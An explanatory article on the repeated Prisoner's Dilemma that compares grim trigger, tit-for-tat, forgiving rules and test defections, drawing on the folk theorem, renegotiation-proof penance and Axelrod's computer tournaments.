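# Playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with an unknown partner: grim trigger, tit-for-tat, forgiveness and testing

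## The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a stranger

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing the other's choice. A player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. In the repeated version, the same two players meet round after round and remember the earlier rounds, so each can reward or punish the other's past choices. Researchers have used the game to model tariff disputes, arms races, favours between legislators and the behaviour of bacteria.

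Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation, and in early 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story that gave the game its name, in which a prosecutor offers each of two prisoners leniency for confessing against the other. Flood and Dresher also showed a draft of their report to John Nash and printed ten sentences of his comments in a footnote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Nash already saw that a game with a fixed number of rounds differs from an open-ended one, in which the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation.

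### One round, and a known number of rounds

The payoffs below are the ones Axelrod used in his computer tournaments, described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). The player's own payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 3, R = 3 | S = 0, T = 5 |
| **Player defects** | T = 5, S = 0 | P = 1, P = 1 |

T is the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, and S the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The second condition matters only when the game is repeated, because without it two players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating every round. Here, each player averages 2.5 a round by taking turns and 3 by always cooperating.

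In a single round, if the partner cooperates, defection earns 5 and cooperation earns 3. If the partner defects, defection earns 1 and cooperation earns 0. Defection *dominates* cooperation because it earns more either way, and a player can see this without knowing anything about the partner.

Repetition alone does not change this. Suppose both players know that they will play exactly ten rounds. Nothing follows the tenth round, so it is an ordinary single game and both defect. Both can foresee this in the ninth round, and since nothing they do then can change the tenth, neither has a reason to cooperate. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this argument backward induction. If both players follow it, each scores 10 points instead of the 30 each would have earned through mutual cooperation.

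The argument requires each player to be rational, to know that the other is, to know that the other knows it, and so on. It also requires each to keep expecting the partner to defect in the next round, even after a long run of rounds without a defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that real people play long games of fixed length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds.

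Small doubts are enough to explain this cooperation. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) traced the cooperation observed in experiments to incomplete information about the other player. In the simplest case, a rational player thinks the partner may be committed to tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move), and there are then equilibria in which both players defect only near the end. Doubt about the number of rounds can have a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the length makes cooperation possible. Cooperation among rational players is not guaranteed in these games, however, since they also have equilibria with very little of it.

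### An uncertain end

The standard way to block backward induction is to give the game no known last round. After each round another one follows with probability δ, the continuation probability. The same number can stand for impatience: a payoff one round away counts δ times as much as a payoff now. For the arithmetic it makes little difference which reading one prefers. A payoff of 1 in every round is worth

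1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + … = 1/(1 − δ),

so at δ = 0.9, where the game lasts ten rounds on average, an unbroken string of mutual cooperation is worth 30 and an unbroken string of mutual defection 10. As δ falls towards zero the game shrinks to a single round, and defection is again the only sensible move.

A constant δ is an idealisation. It makes another round as likely after a million rounds as after one, so there is no upper limit from which backward induction can start. Every real relationship arguably has such a limit. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a shopkeeper and a customer who made one sale a second for a thousand years would still make fewer than a trillion sales. If the players could see δ dropping towards zero, and could work out the round at which the future stops outweighing an immediate gain, the unravelling could start there.

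Axelrod assumes that the players cannot make binding promises or threats, watch each other deal with third parties, leave the game, or change each other's payoffs. A player can therefore judge a stranger only by the moves made so far. The players may talk, but neither has reason to rely on what the other says, because nothing enforces it.

### Rules of play

A strategy, or rule, is a complete plan that specifies what to do next after every possible history of both players' moves. The plan may involve chance, so *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) defines a strategy as a function from histories to a probability of cooperating. Even without chance, a game of three rounds has 21 situations in which a player may have to move (one at the start, four after the first round, and sixteen after the second). With two possible moves in each, there are 2²¹ strategies,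 or over two million.

Most of the literature uses only a handful of strategies. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studies the simplest family, the "reactive" rules. Such a rule specifies a first move, the probability p of cooperating after the partner has just cooperated, and the probability q of cooperating after the partner has just defected. Tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0. A player who always cooperates has p = q = 1, and one who always defects has p = q = 0. Rules with a longer memory, such as grim trigger, do not fit into this family because they can still respond to a defection from many rounds ago.

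The table lists the main rules and how each responds when a partner who has always cooperated defects once and then goes back to cooperating. Both players have followed their rules without accidents up to that defection.

| Rule | How it plays | Its next four moves |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | Always cooperates | C C C C |
| Unconditional defector | Always defects | D D D D |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects for ever | D D D D |
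| k-strikes grim trigger (here k = 2) | The same, but the partner's k-th defection sets it off | C C C C |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies the partner's last move | D C C C |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat that lets a defection pass with a fixed probability | D with probability 2/3, otherwise C; then C C C |
| Tit for two tats | Defects only after two defections in a row | C C C C |
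| Two tits for tat | Defects twice after each defection | D D C C |
| Gradual tit-for-tat | Punishes each new defection with a longer run of defections, then cooperates twice | D C C C |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Cooperates first; repeats its last move after a payoff of T or R, changes it after P or S | D D D D |

Except for the k-strikes rule, the definitions follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. That list also gives the probability that generous tit-for-tat cooperates after its partner defects, which is the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). At these payoffs the two values are 1/3 and 1/2, so the probability is 1/3.

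Every rule in the table except the unconditional defector is *nice*, meaning that it is never the first to defect. All the nice rules except the unconditional cooperator are conditional cooperators. They start by cooperating and continue only if the partner cooperates too, although some tolerate more defection than others.

The last row may be surprising, because win-stay, lose-shift has a reputation for restoring cooperation quickly. When the partner defects once, the rule earns 0 for cooperating, so it switches to defection. The partner has meanwhile gone back to cooperating, so this defection earns 5, and the rule keeps defecting for as long as the partner cooperates. If the partner defects again, both earn 1, and the rule switches back to cooperation. A partner who wants to restore cooperation must therefore cooperate with tit-for-tat but defect once more against win-stay, lose-shift,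 and a player who doesn't know which rule it faces can't tell which move to make.

Several rows are also identical. A player who defects once and then sees the partner cooperate for four rounds could be facing an unconditional cooperator or a two-strikes grim trigger, which would defect forever after a second defection. The record is even less informative before the first defection. Any two nice rules cooperate with each other in every round, so their moves don't show how either would respond to a defection.

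### Why no rule is best against every partner

A player can ignore whom it is facing in the single game, but not in the repeated game if the future matters enough. Axelrod's first proposition is that when δ is sufficiently high, no strategy is best against every strategy the other player might use.

Two possible partners are enough for the proof. The first is an unconditional cooperator. Nothing the player does changes this partner's moves, so the player earns 5 in each round by defecting and 3 by cooperating. The best reply is to defect in every round, for a total of T/(1 − δ), and any rule that ever cooperates with this partner earns less. A rule that is best against every partner would therefore have to defect in the first round.

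Now let the partner play grim trigger. After a defection in the first round this partner defects for ever, and the most a player can then collect is P in each later round. The total is T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating throughout would have earned R/(1 − δ). Cooperation is the better course when

R/(1 − δ) > T + δP/(1 − δ), that is, when δ > (T − R)/(T − P).

At the payoffs used here, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. Above it, a best reply to grim trigger must cooperate in the first round, while a best reply to the unconditional cooperator must defect. A rule has to choose its first move before the partner has made one, so no rule can be a best reply to both. Choosing at random does not help, because any chance of cooperating lowers the expected payoff against the unconditional cooperator, and any chance of defecting lowers it against grim trigger.

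Axelrod's own proof uses an unconditional defector instead of the unconditional cooperator used here. It works just as well, because the best reply to an unconditional defector also begins with a defection. The version with the cooperator is more instructive for a player who meets a stranger, because both possible partners are nice and so look exactly alike until somebody defects.

At δ = 0.9, always defecting earns 50 against the unconditional cooperator and 14 against grim trigger, while always cooperating earns 30 against either.

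Preparing for an unknown opponent's most damaging move can work in chess, but Axelrod points out that it does not work in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Chess players' interests are completely opposed, whereas the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A player who expects defection will defect and so bring about the punishment it feared, even from a partner who was ready to cooperate forever.

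Looking for an equilibrium, a pair of rules that are best replies to each other, doesn't help much either. Two players of tit-for-tat are in equilibrium when δ is high enough, but so are two unconditional defectors at any δ. The folk theorems show that a range of outcomes between these can be equilibrium outcomes too. Being in equilibrium also requires that a player's rule fit the partner's, and a player who meets a stranger can't know whether it does.

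Some choices are still better than others, because a player who could put a probability on each kind of partner could work out which rule earns the most on average. The proof shows only that no rule makes such beliefs unnecessary.

### What a single defection can do

Suppose both players have cooperated in every round so far, and one considers a test defection, meaning a single unprovoked defection to learn how the partner responds. If the partner is an unconditional cooperator, the player is giving up 2 points a round by not defecting, a loss worth 20 at δ = 0.9, and one defection might reveal this. If the partner plays grim trigger, the same defection ends cooperation for good, and the player loses at least 16 points. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, the player gets 5 in the first round, 0 in the next by cooperating while the partner retaliates, and 3 a round after that, for a total of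 29.3 instead of the 30 from unbroken cooperation. Whether the test is worth making depends on how likely the player thinks each of these partners is.

There are four competing strategies for playing with a stranger. The first is to play grim trigger, so that any partner who understands the threat has more to lose than to gain by defecting. The second is to play tit-for-tat, which punishes a defection immediately and returns to cooperation as soon as the partner does. The third is to forgive some defections, because a cycle of retaliation hurts both players more than an occasional loss does. The fourth is to defect as a test, then exploit the partner if they don't retaliate and go back to cooperating if they do. These strategies are less independent than they look, because the first three are ways of responding to a defection like the one the fourth recommends. Testing does worse as more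 players adopt grim trigger and better as more players forgive.

The right answer depends on facts that the payoff matrix leaves out. Players sometimes make a move they did not intend or misread their partner's, and this noise makes a defection weak evidence of bad intent and can trigger retaliation that nobody intended. The answer also depends on the mix of partners, because a player has good reason to look for unconditional cooperators if they are common, but little if most partners cooperate conditionally. A high δ makes the game longer on average, which leaves more rounds to profit from what a test has revealed but also more rounds to suffer from a partner who does not forgive. Finally, strategies differ in whether their retaliation can be undone. Tit-for-tat cooperates again after the player cooperates once. Win-stay, lose-shift does so after the player defects once more, and grim trigger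 never does.

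## The case for permanent retaliation

Grim trigger, the rule of permanent retaliation, owes its standard form to James Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). A supergame is an endless sequence of ordinary games between the same players, and Friedman's main case was a few firms competing in the same market period after period. As Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) describe his solution in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, the players keep to a pattern that gives each of them more than the equilibrium of the single game, and after any departure they switch to that equilibrium for good. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection, so the solution becomes grim trigger.

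Friedman argued that the usual notion of a "threat" makes no sense in a game of this kind, and spoke of "temptation" instead. That word suits the calculation, in which a player weighs the temptation to defect now against later losses.

### When the threat is enough

Two grim players can sustain cooperation if δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is 1/2 at the usual payoffs. With those payoffs, a player who defects gains 2 points at once and loses 2 in every later round, so the later rounds together must count for at least as much as the present one. Cooperation would just hold if a fair coin toss after each round decided whether the game continued. Waiting to defect doesn't help, because the trade-off is the same in every round.

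We also need to check whether a player would really carry out the punishment. Once the partner is going to defect for ever, defecting earns 1 a round and cooperating earns 0, so neither player would want to stop punishing alone. Game theorists call an equilibrium *subgame-perfect* if the players' rules remain best replies to each other after every possible history, including histories the rules would never produce. Two grim players are in such an equilibrium if they treat any defection, including their own, as the trigger. Friedman claimed only that his strategies are best replies to each other at the start of the game, but Fudenberg and Maskin point out that they are also subgame-perfect.

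### Why nothing deters more

A partner who defects in every round earns at least P in each, whatever the other player does, so no punishment can hold a sensible partner below P. Grim trigger holds the partner to P in every round after a defection, which is the harshest punishment possible. If grim trigger cannot sustain unbroken cooperation at some δ, no other rule can.

This is a simple case of a general result. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, introduced optimal penal codes, in which any deviation leads to the worst equilibrium for the player who deviated. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, that equilibrium is permanent mutual defection, whichever player deviated.

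Grim trigger can deter defection that milder rules don't when future rounds carry less weight. At δ = 0.6, a partner who always cooperates earns 7.5 in total. Defecting against grim trigger earns 6.5, so the partner cooperates. Against tit-for-tat, the partner can alternate between defecting and cooperating, earning 5 and 0 in turn for a total of 7.8, which is more than steady cooperation earns.

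Besides deterring defection, permanent retaliation protects a player against partners who cannot be deterred. An unconditional defector exploits grim trigger only in the first round. At δ = 0.9, the grim player ends with 9 points, compared with the 10 it could have had by defecting from the start. No partner can collect T from a grim player twice, because the player never cooperates again after the first time.

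How much should a player worry about that lost round? The condition on δ has no place for S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, and Blonski and Spagnolo, in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, object to this omission. A player who isn't sure that the partner will cooperate surely cares what happens if it doesn't. Consider a player who must choose between grim trigger and unconditional defection, and expects the partner to use one of the same two rules. At δ = 0.9 the player's totals are:

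| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays grim trigger** | 30 | 9 |
| **Player always defects** | 14 | 10 |

Grim trigger gains 16 if the partner is willing to cooperate and loses 1 if not. It is the better choice when the chance of a grim partner exceeds 1 in 17, or about 6%.

Blonski and Spagnolo use a stricter test called risk dominance, from the game theorists Harsanyi and Selten. For two rules like these, the test selects the one that does better against a partner equally likely to use either. They find that cooperation fails the test over a significant part of the range in which it is an equilibrium. At the payoffs used here, grim trigger passes only if δ is at least 0.6, rather than 0.5, a small difference that hardly matters in a long game. Tit-for-tat would earn the same four totals in the table, though, so a preference for grim trigger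 over tit-for-tat has to rest on deterrence rather than protection.

### The folk theorem and its many equilibria

Friedman's result is one of the folk theorems, so called because game theorists knew the first of them in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theorem applies to any pattern of play that gives each player more than P per round on average. If the players are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which they follow that pattern, or one with almost exactly the same payoffs.

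The proof uses a grim trigger to enforce the pattern. Both players do what the pattern prescribes, and if either departs from it, the other defects forever. If δ is high enough, the momentary gain from departing is smaller than the losses that follow.

Unbroken cooperation is one such pattern, but there are many others, and some are unfair. Suppose that player A defects in every second round while player B always cooperates. A averages about 4 points a round and B about 1.5. B would much prefer ordinary cooperation, but accepting this pattern is better than the permanent mutual defection that would follow if B defected. At δ = 0.9, just before a round in which A will defect, B can expect 14.2 points from cooperating and 10 from defecting. Just before a round in which A will cooperate, B can expect 15.8 from cooperating and 14 from defecting. So neither player has a reason to break the pattern.

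The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that, for any fraction between zero and one, there is an equilibrium in which the players cooperate with each other in that fraction of the rounds. The theorem shows that permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation in every round, but it can also sustain exploitation or cooperation in only some rounds.

This is awkward for a player who meets a stranger, because each equilibrium requires both players to have the same pattern in mind. Farrell (2023), in *The Oligopoly Problem, Trigger Strategies, and "Coordinated Effects"*, stresses that game theory assumes this common understanding and does not derive it. In Farrell's example, two firms use trigger strategies, but one counts any price below $100 as cheating and the other any price below $101. The first firm charges $100, the second takes this for cheating, and a price war follows after a single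 period. Two grim players can fail in the same way. If A thinks they have settled on taking turns and B thinks they have settled on unbroken cooperation, A's first scheduled defection ends cooperation for good. Farrell also warns against treating the theorem as a recommendation to use trigger strategies. They are prominent in the theory because they make the proofs easy, and milder rules can often sustain the same outcomes.

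A defender of grim trigger can reply that unbroken cooperation is the obvious guess because it treats the players alike, gives them the highest joint total and needs no schedule. Theorists usually assume that players will settle on an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both. That assumption alone doesn't rule out the pattern in which A exploits B every second round, since any change that helps B hurts A. The reply seems good for a game with two moves and equal players. It would be weaker in a price war, where firms differ in size and can choose from many prices.

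### A threat the partner has not heard of

Even if both players intend to keep cooperating, the partner may not know what will happen if it defects. Farrell observes that a punitive response makes sense as a deterrent only if the other side foresees it or learns to foresee it. Grim trigger is badly suited to teaching this, because it makes the same moves as an unconditional cooperator until the partner first defects. It then defects permanently, so the partner learns of the punishment too late to avoid it.

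Suppose that the partner gives probability g to facing grim trigger and probability 1 − g to facing an unconditional cooperator. Cooperating earns R/(1 − δ) either way. Defecting throughout earns T/(1 − δ) against the cooperator and T + δP/(1 − δ) against grim trigger. Comparing the averages, the partner should cooperate only if

g × δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

This is the old condition with g × δ in place of δ, so doubt about the threat has the same effect as a shorter future. At δ = 0.9, the partner must think grim trigger is at least 56% likely, and this minimum stays at or above 50% however patient the partner is.

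The partner's ignorance hurts the grim player too. A partner might defect once out of curiosity, cooperate in the next round, and be willing to keep cooperating if the player does. Counting from the defection, at δ = 0.9, a tit-for-tat player gets 0, then 5, then 3 a round, for a discounted total of 28.8. A grim player also gets 0 and then 5, but the partner then sees that the player is still defecting and defects as well. The grim player gets 1 a round from then on, for a total of 12.6.

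A partner learns little from a player's announcement that they will play grim trigger. Anyone can make the announcement without giving anything up, and a player who would in fact forgive everything has the same reason to make it as one who means it.

A better reply is that the partner doesn't need to know this particular player's rule, only to think that such rules are common enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case from a rerun of Axelrod's tournament in the mid-2000s. Li, who wrote the winning program, could have used a three-move opening to tell the familiar rules apart, but it began with a defection, which would have destroyed any chance of cooperating with grim trigger. Li instead used six rounds of tit-for-tat, which was slower and less accurate but safer. The possibility of meeting grim players was enough to deter Li from opening with a defection. But Li had studied the earlier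 tournaments and knew the program might face such players. A partner without that knowledge wouldn't have the same reason to hold back, and we can't work out from theory how many strangers, whether people or programs, are like Li.

### One accident

So far every defection has been deliberate. Now suppose that each time a player means to cooperate, there is a 1% chance that the move comes out as a defection. Both players avoid an accident in a given round with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, which leaves a probability of 0.0199 that at least one of them slips. The expected number of rounds up to and including the first slip is

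1 × 0.0199 + 2 × 0.9801 × 0.0199 + 3 × 0.9801² × 0.0199 + … = 1/0.0199 ≈ 50.

Two grim players who both want to cooperate forever will therefore cooperate for about 50 rounds on average. They will more likely than not have stopped by round 35.

How much this matters depends on how long the game lasts. At δ = 0.9, an accident happens in only about 17% of games, and the players average roughly 2.7 points a round instead of 3. At δ = 0.99, where the average game lasts 100 rounds, an accident happens in about 67% of games and the average falls to about 1.7. A longer expected game therefore makes the threat of permanent retaliation more powerful, but also makes it more likely that an accident will trigger it.

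The natural defence of permanent retaliation is that tolerance invites defection. A partner that knows its first defection will go unpunished will defect once, and at δ = 0.9 it then earns 5 + 27 = 32 instead of the 30 it would earn by always cooperating. A k-strikes grim trigger has this weakness, and it only postpones the breakdown of cooperation.

The defence shows that a player shouldn't ignore defections, but not that the punishment has to last for ever. Defecting gains the offender 2, and each round of mutual defection then lowers the offender's payoff by 2, before discounting. At δ = 0.9, two rounds of punishment are therefore enough (0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, which is more than 1). At δ = 0.6 it takes three. The necessary punishment grows without limit only as δ falls towards 1/2. Fudenberg and Maskin's own proof for two players uses punishments of fixed length, after which the players return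 to the original pattern. In a long game, then, nearly all of grim trigger's retaliation is unnecessary, and with noise the excess greatly reduces the players' payoffs. A limited punishment does require a partner who knows when it is over, which is again an understanding that strangers may not share.

### Starting afresh

After the trigger, each player can expect 10 points from continued defection at δ = 0.9. If they agreed to cooperate again, each could expect 30, so both have a reason to abandon the punishment.

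Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, think that the players would agree to abandon a permanent punishment, at least if they can talk. Subgame perfection guarantees that neither player wants to abandon the punishment alone, but both may still want to abandon it together. Farrell and Maskin see an inconsistency in the usual argument, because players who believe that cooperation is sustainable will hardly give it up for good after one defection. But if a partner expects a fresh start, the threat of punishment no longer deters defection. Defecting and being forgiven earns the same 32 points as a free first strike, so the partner defects and has the same reason to do it again.

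One reply is that some players cannot renegotiate. Two programs that cannot communicate, and whose rules were fixed before the game, will carry out the punishment however much both lose. This reply is reasonable for programs but weak for people.

The other reply changes the punishment. Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium *weakly renegotiation-proof* if none of its continuations is worse for both players than another. Grim trigger fails this test because both players prefer the cooperative phase to the punishment. Farrell conjectured in 1983 that only permanent defection would pass in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Van Damme (1989) disproved this in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* by finding punishments that benefit the punisher.

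They require a player who defects to do penance by cooperating for a set number of rounds while the other player defects. Then both go back to cooperating. The penance starts again if the offender defects during it. If the punisher fails to punish, the offender is excused and the punisher has to do penance instead.

With one round of penance at δ = 0.9, the numbers are these:

- An offender who accepts the penance gets 0 and then cooperation, worth 27. Refusing for one round and then accepting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 27 = 25.3, so the offender accepts.
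- The punisher gets 5 and then cooperation, worth 32. That is more than the 30 from letting the matter drop, so the punisher has no interest in a fresh start.
- A player who considers defecting in the first place expects 5 + 0.9 × 27 = 29.3, which is less than 30.

The last margin is thin, but the players can widen it with a longer penance. With a ten-round penance, the offender's prospects at its start are worth 10.5, barely more than the 10 from permanent mutual defection. An initial defection then earns 14.4 in total, compared with 14 against grim trigger, so the penance deters defection almost as well even though it is temporary. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, report from van Damme's work that requiring renegotiation-proofness does not change the values of δ at which cooperation can be sustained.

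Players also lose far fewer points after an accident with penance than with grim trigger. During penance, they earn a combined 5 points a round instead of 6, because one gets T and the other S. Under grim trigger, they earn a combined 2 points a round forever.

All this makes permanent retaliation look unnecessary between players who understand each other, but the case against it is weaker between strangers. The offender has to know that it is doing penance, how long the penance lasts, and that the partner's defections during it are not a new offence. An offender who doesn't know the arrangement sees only a partner defecting against a cooperator, and may well defect in return, which restarts the penance. Grim trigger requires no such cooperation from the offender, so a player can use it against anyone.

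## The case for tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat requires no more understanding from the partner than grim trigger does, and it is far less severe because its punishment ends once the partner cooperates again. The main argument for it is its success in computer tournaments. In 1980 Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, published the results of two tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and tit-for-tat won both.

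### The first tournament

Axelrod thought earlier research offered little help to someone who wanted to play the game well. Most laboratory subjects were new to it, and theorists often changed its rules in ways that removed the dilemma. So in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) recruited tournament entrants, mainly game theorists, and asked each for a program that would choose a move given the history of the match so far.

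Psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists submitted fourteen programs. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that cooperated or defected at random. Every match lasted 200 moves, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and Axelrod ran the tournament five times to get steadier averages. Two programs would score 600 each in a match if they always cooperated and 200 each if they always defected.

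Tit-for-tat came first, with an average of 504 points a match. It was submitted by Anatol Rapoport, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, and at four lines it was the shortest program entered. Most entrants knew it had done well in a preliminary tournament, and many submitted modified versions, none of which scored as well.

Eight of the fifteen programs were nice, counting those that defected only in the last few moves. They took the top eight places, averaging between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Two nice programs earned about 600 points each when they met, and every nice program played eight of its fifteen matches against a nice partner.

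What separated the nice programs from each other was how they did against the rest. One of them, FRIEDMAN, was grim trigger, submitted by the same James Friedman who had given the rule its standard form. Axelrod writes in his book that it scored lowest of the nice rules, although his table puts it seventh with 473.4 points, just above another nice program with 471.8. It finished 31 points a match behind tit-for-tat, and the table shows where the difference came from:

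| Partner | Tit-for-tat's score | Grim trigger's score |
|---|---|---|
| DOWNING | 597 | 207 |
| GRAASKAMP | 597 | 307 |
| The random program | 441 | 598 |

DOWNING was designed to estimate how its partner responded to its moves, and it began every match with two defections. Tit-for-tat punished these defections, and the two programs then cooperated almost without a break, whereas grim trigger never cooperated again. Permanent defection worked better against the random program, which punishment could not influence. Without the matches against DOWNING and GRAASKAMP, grim trigger would have averaged about 16 points more than tit-for-tat. The tournament therefore shows that forgiveness helps with partners that will return to cooperation, and that the size of the benefit depends on how many such partners there are.

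Tit-for-tat was not the best possible entry. Axelrod found three other rules that would have won, including tit for two tats, which he had sent to the entrants as a sample program but nobody had submitted.

### The second tournament

*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports a second tournament, whose entrants received a detailed analysis of the first. Axelrod received 62 entries from six countries and again added a random program. The entrants ranged from a ten-year-old computer hobbyist to professors of physics and evolutionary biology. This time each match had a 0.346% chance of ending after every move, so entrants could not plan to defect on the last one. Axelrod drew match lengths of 63 to 308 moves, with an average of 151, so unbroken cooperation was worth an average of 453 points per match.

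Tit-for-tat had won the first tournament, and the rules allowed anyone to enter it in the second. Only Rapoport did, and it won again. Its lead over the runner-up was tiny, 434.7 points to 433.9, but it finished ahead of 61 entrants who knew they had to beat it. Nice programs did well again, taking fourteen of the top fifteen places. The only nice program in the bottom fifteen was Friedman's, which came 52nd.

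Axelrod then asked whether a different mix of entrants would have changed the winner. The results of five programs predicted almost all of the variation in the overall scores, so each could stand for a broad type of partner. He constructed six hypothetical tournaments by making each type five times as important in turn, then doing the same for the variation that the five did not explain. Tit-for-tat won five of the tournaments and came second in the other, which is good evidence that its victory did not depend on the exact proportions of the entries. But all six tournaments used the same programs, and a new entrant could still have beaten it, as Li's program did in the mid-2000s rerun.

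### Simulated generations

If people drop rules that do badly and copy rules that do well, a successful rule has to keep doing well as its competitors change. To study this, Axelrod imagined an animal species whose members played the game with each other, each following one of the programs from the second tournament. All the programs began in equal numbers. In each generation, he multiplied each program's numbers by its average score against the current population and used the results to set the proportions for the next generation. He called the simulation ecological rather than evolutionary because no new rules could appear.

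Suppose a population starts with equal shares of unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and tit-for-tat players, and that δ = 0.9. The defectors do best at first, averaging 24.7 points against 23 for tit-for-tat and 20 for the cooperators, because they score 50 points against each cooperator. Their average falls as cooperators become rarer, and their share of the population peaks at about 41% in the fifth generation. By the ninth, more than half the population plays tit-for-tat.

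In Axelrod's simulation, HARRINGTON, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, grew for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker programs. Then those programs died out, and by the thousandth generation HARRINGTON had disappeared too. Tit-for-tat led from the beginning, and after a thousand generations it was still growing faster than any other rule.

However, the simulation could only select from the programs that people had sent in. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, attributes the success of cooperation in Axelrod's work to this restriction. In Nachbar's own simulations of fixed-length games, defection eventually drives out cooperation, although partial cooperation can flourish for a long time first.

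### Winning without beating anyone

Axelrod attributes tit-for-tat's record to four properties: it is nice, provocable, forgiving and clear. Niceness and forgiveness explain much of the first tournament's results. Provocability, or responding to an unprovoked defection, mattered more in the second. By then some entrants expected forgiving opponents and wrote programs such as TESTER and TRANQUILIZER to exploit them. Tit-for-tat still earned 452 points with TESTER and 446 with TRANQUILIZER, close to the 453 for full cooperation, because it retaliated at once. Tit for two tats, which waits for a second consecutive defection before retaliating, came only 24th.

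Tit-for-tat's clarity addresses a weakness of grim trigger, whose partners learn of the punishment only when it is too late to avoid it. A partner who defects against tit-for-tat sees the response in the next round and can still change course. Many of the more elaborate programs were so hard to read that they looked random, and a partner has no reason to cooperate with a player who seems to ignore the partner's moves. Axelrod admits that clarity helps most when partners are already looking for tit-for-tat, as the entrants to his second tournament were. A stranger who had never heard of the rule would need longer to recognise it.

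Axelrod also advises players not to be envious. He often had his students play the game in pairs, telling them to score as many points as they could and to ignore the other player's score. They compared scores anyway. Sooner or later one of them defected to get ahead, the other defected to avoid falling behind, and both ended up with fewer points.

Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move, so it defects either as often as the partner or one time fewer. When only one player defects in a round, that player gains 5 points on the other. A tit-for-tat player therefore finishes a match either level with the partner or 5 points behind, before discounting.

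Tit-for-tat can still win a tournament because the winner is the program with the highest total over all its matches. If two tit-for-tat players and an unconditional defector each play the other two, with δ = 0.9, the defector beats both tit-for-tat players 14 to 9. The tit-for-tat players draw 30 to 30 with each other, so each finishes with 39 points and the defector with 28. An unconditional defector never loses a match, but it makes its partners defect, which keeps its own total low.

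All this assumes that players care about their own total points. If a player cares only about the margin over the partner, one player's gain is the other's loss, the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the best rule is to defect in every round. Tit-for-tat also gives up the points it could have gained by exploiting unconditional cooperators.

### How patient the partner must be

A partner who faces tit-for-tat needs to consider only a few plans. Since tit-for-tat remembers just one move, a partner who finds a profitable sequence can keep repeating it, and Axelrod shows that the sequence need be no longer than two moves. The partner can cooperate throughout, defect throughout, or alternate between defecting and cooperating. The totals are:

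- cooperating throughout: R/(1 − δ)
- defecting throughout: T + δP/(1 − δ)
- alternating, beginning with a defection: T + δS + δ²T + δ³S + … = (T + δS)/(1 − δ²)

Cooperation is at least as good as permanent defection if δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), the same condition as for grim trigger. To compare it with alternation, multiply both totals by 1 − δ², which gives R(1 + δ) ≥ T + δS, or

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

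With the usual payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself only if the discount factor δ is at least 2/3. Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns at least as much as always defecting if δ ≥ 1/2, and at least as much as alternating between defection and cooperation if δ ≥ 2/3. At δ = 0.9, always cooperating earns 30, always defecting earns 14, and alternating, starting with defection, earns 26.3.

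A partner who defects once gains 2 points immediately against either strategy. Against grim trigger, the partner then loses 2 points in every later round. Against tit-for-tat, a partner who returns to cooperation loses 3 points in the next round and nothing afterwards. For that single loss of 3 to offset the gain of 2, the next round must count for at least two-thirds as much as this one. The milder punishment therefore requires slightly more patient players here, since δ = 2/3 corresponds to a game of three rounds on average and δ = 1/2, grim trigger's threshold, to a game of two. The gap also depends on S. If cooperating with a defector earned −1 instead of 0, tit-for-tat's threshold would also be 1/2.

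A player can stop valuing future cooperation in the middle of a relationship. Axelrod cites manufacturers close to bankruptcy, whose best customers start claiming that the goods are defective and stop paying because they no longer expect to need the manufacturer's goodwill.

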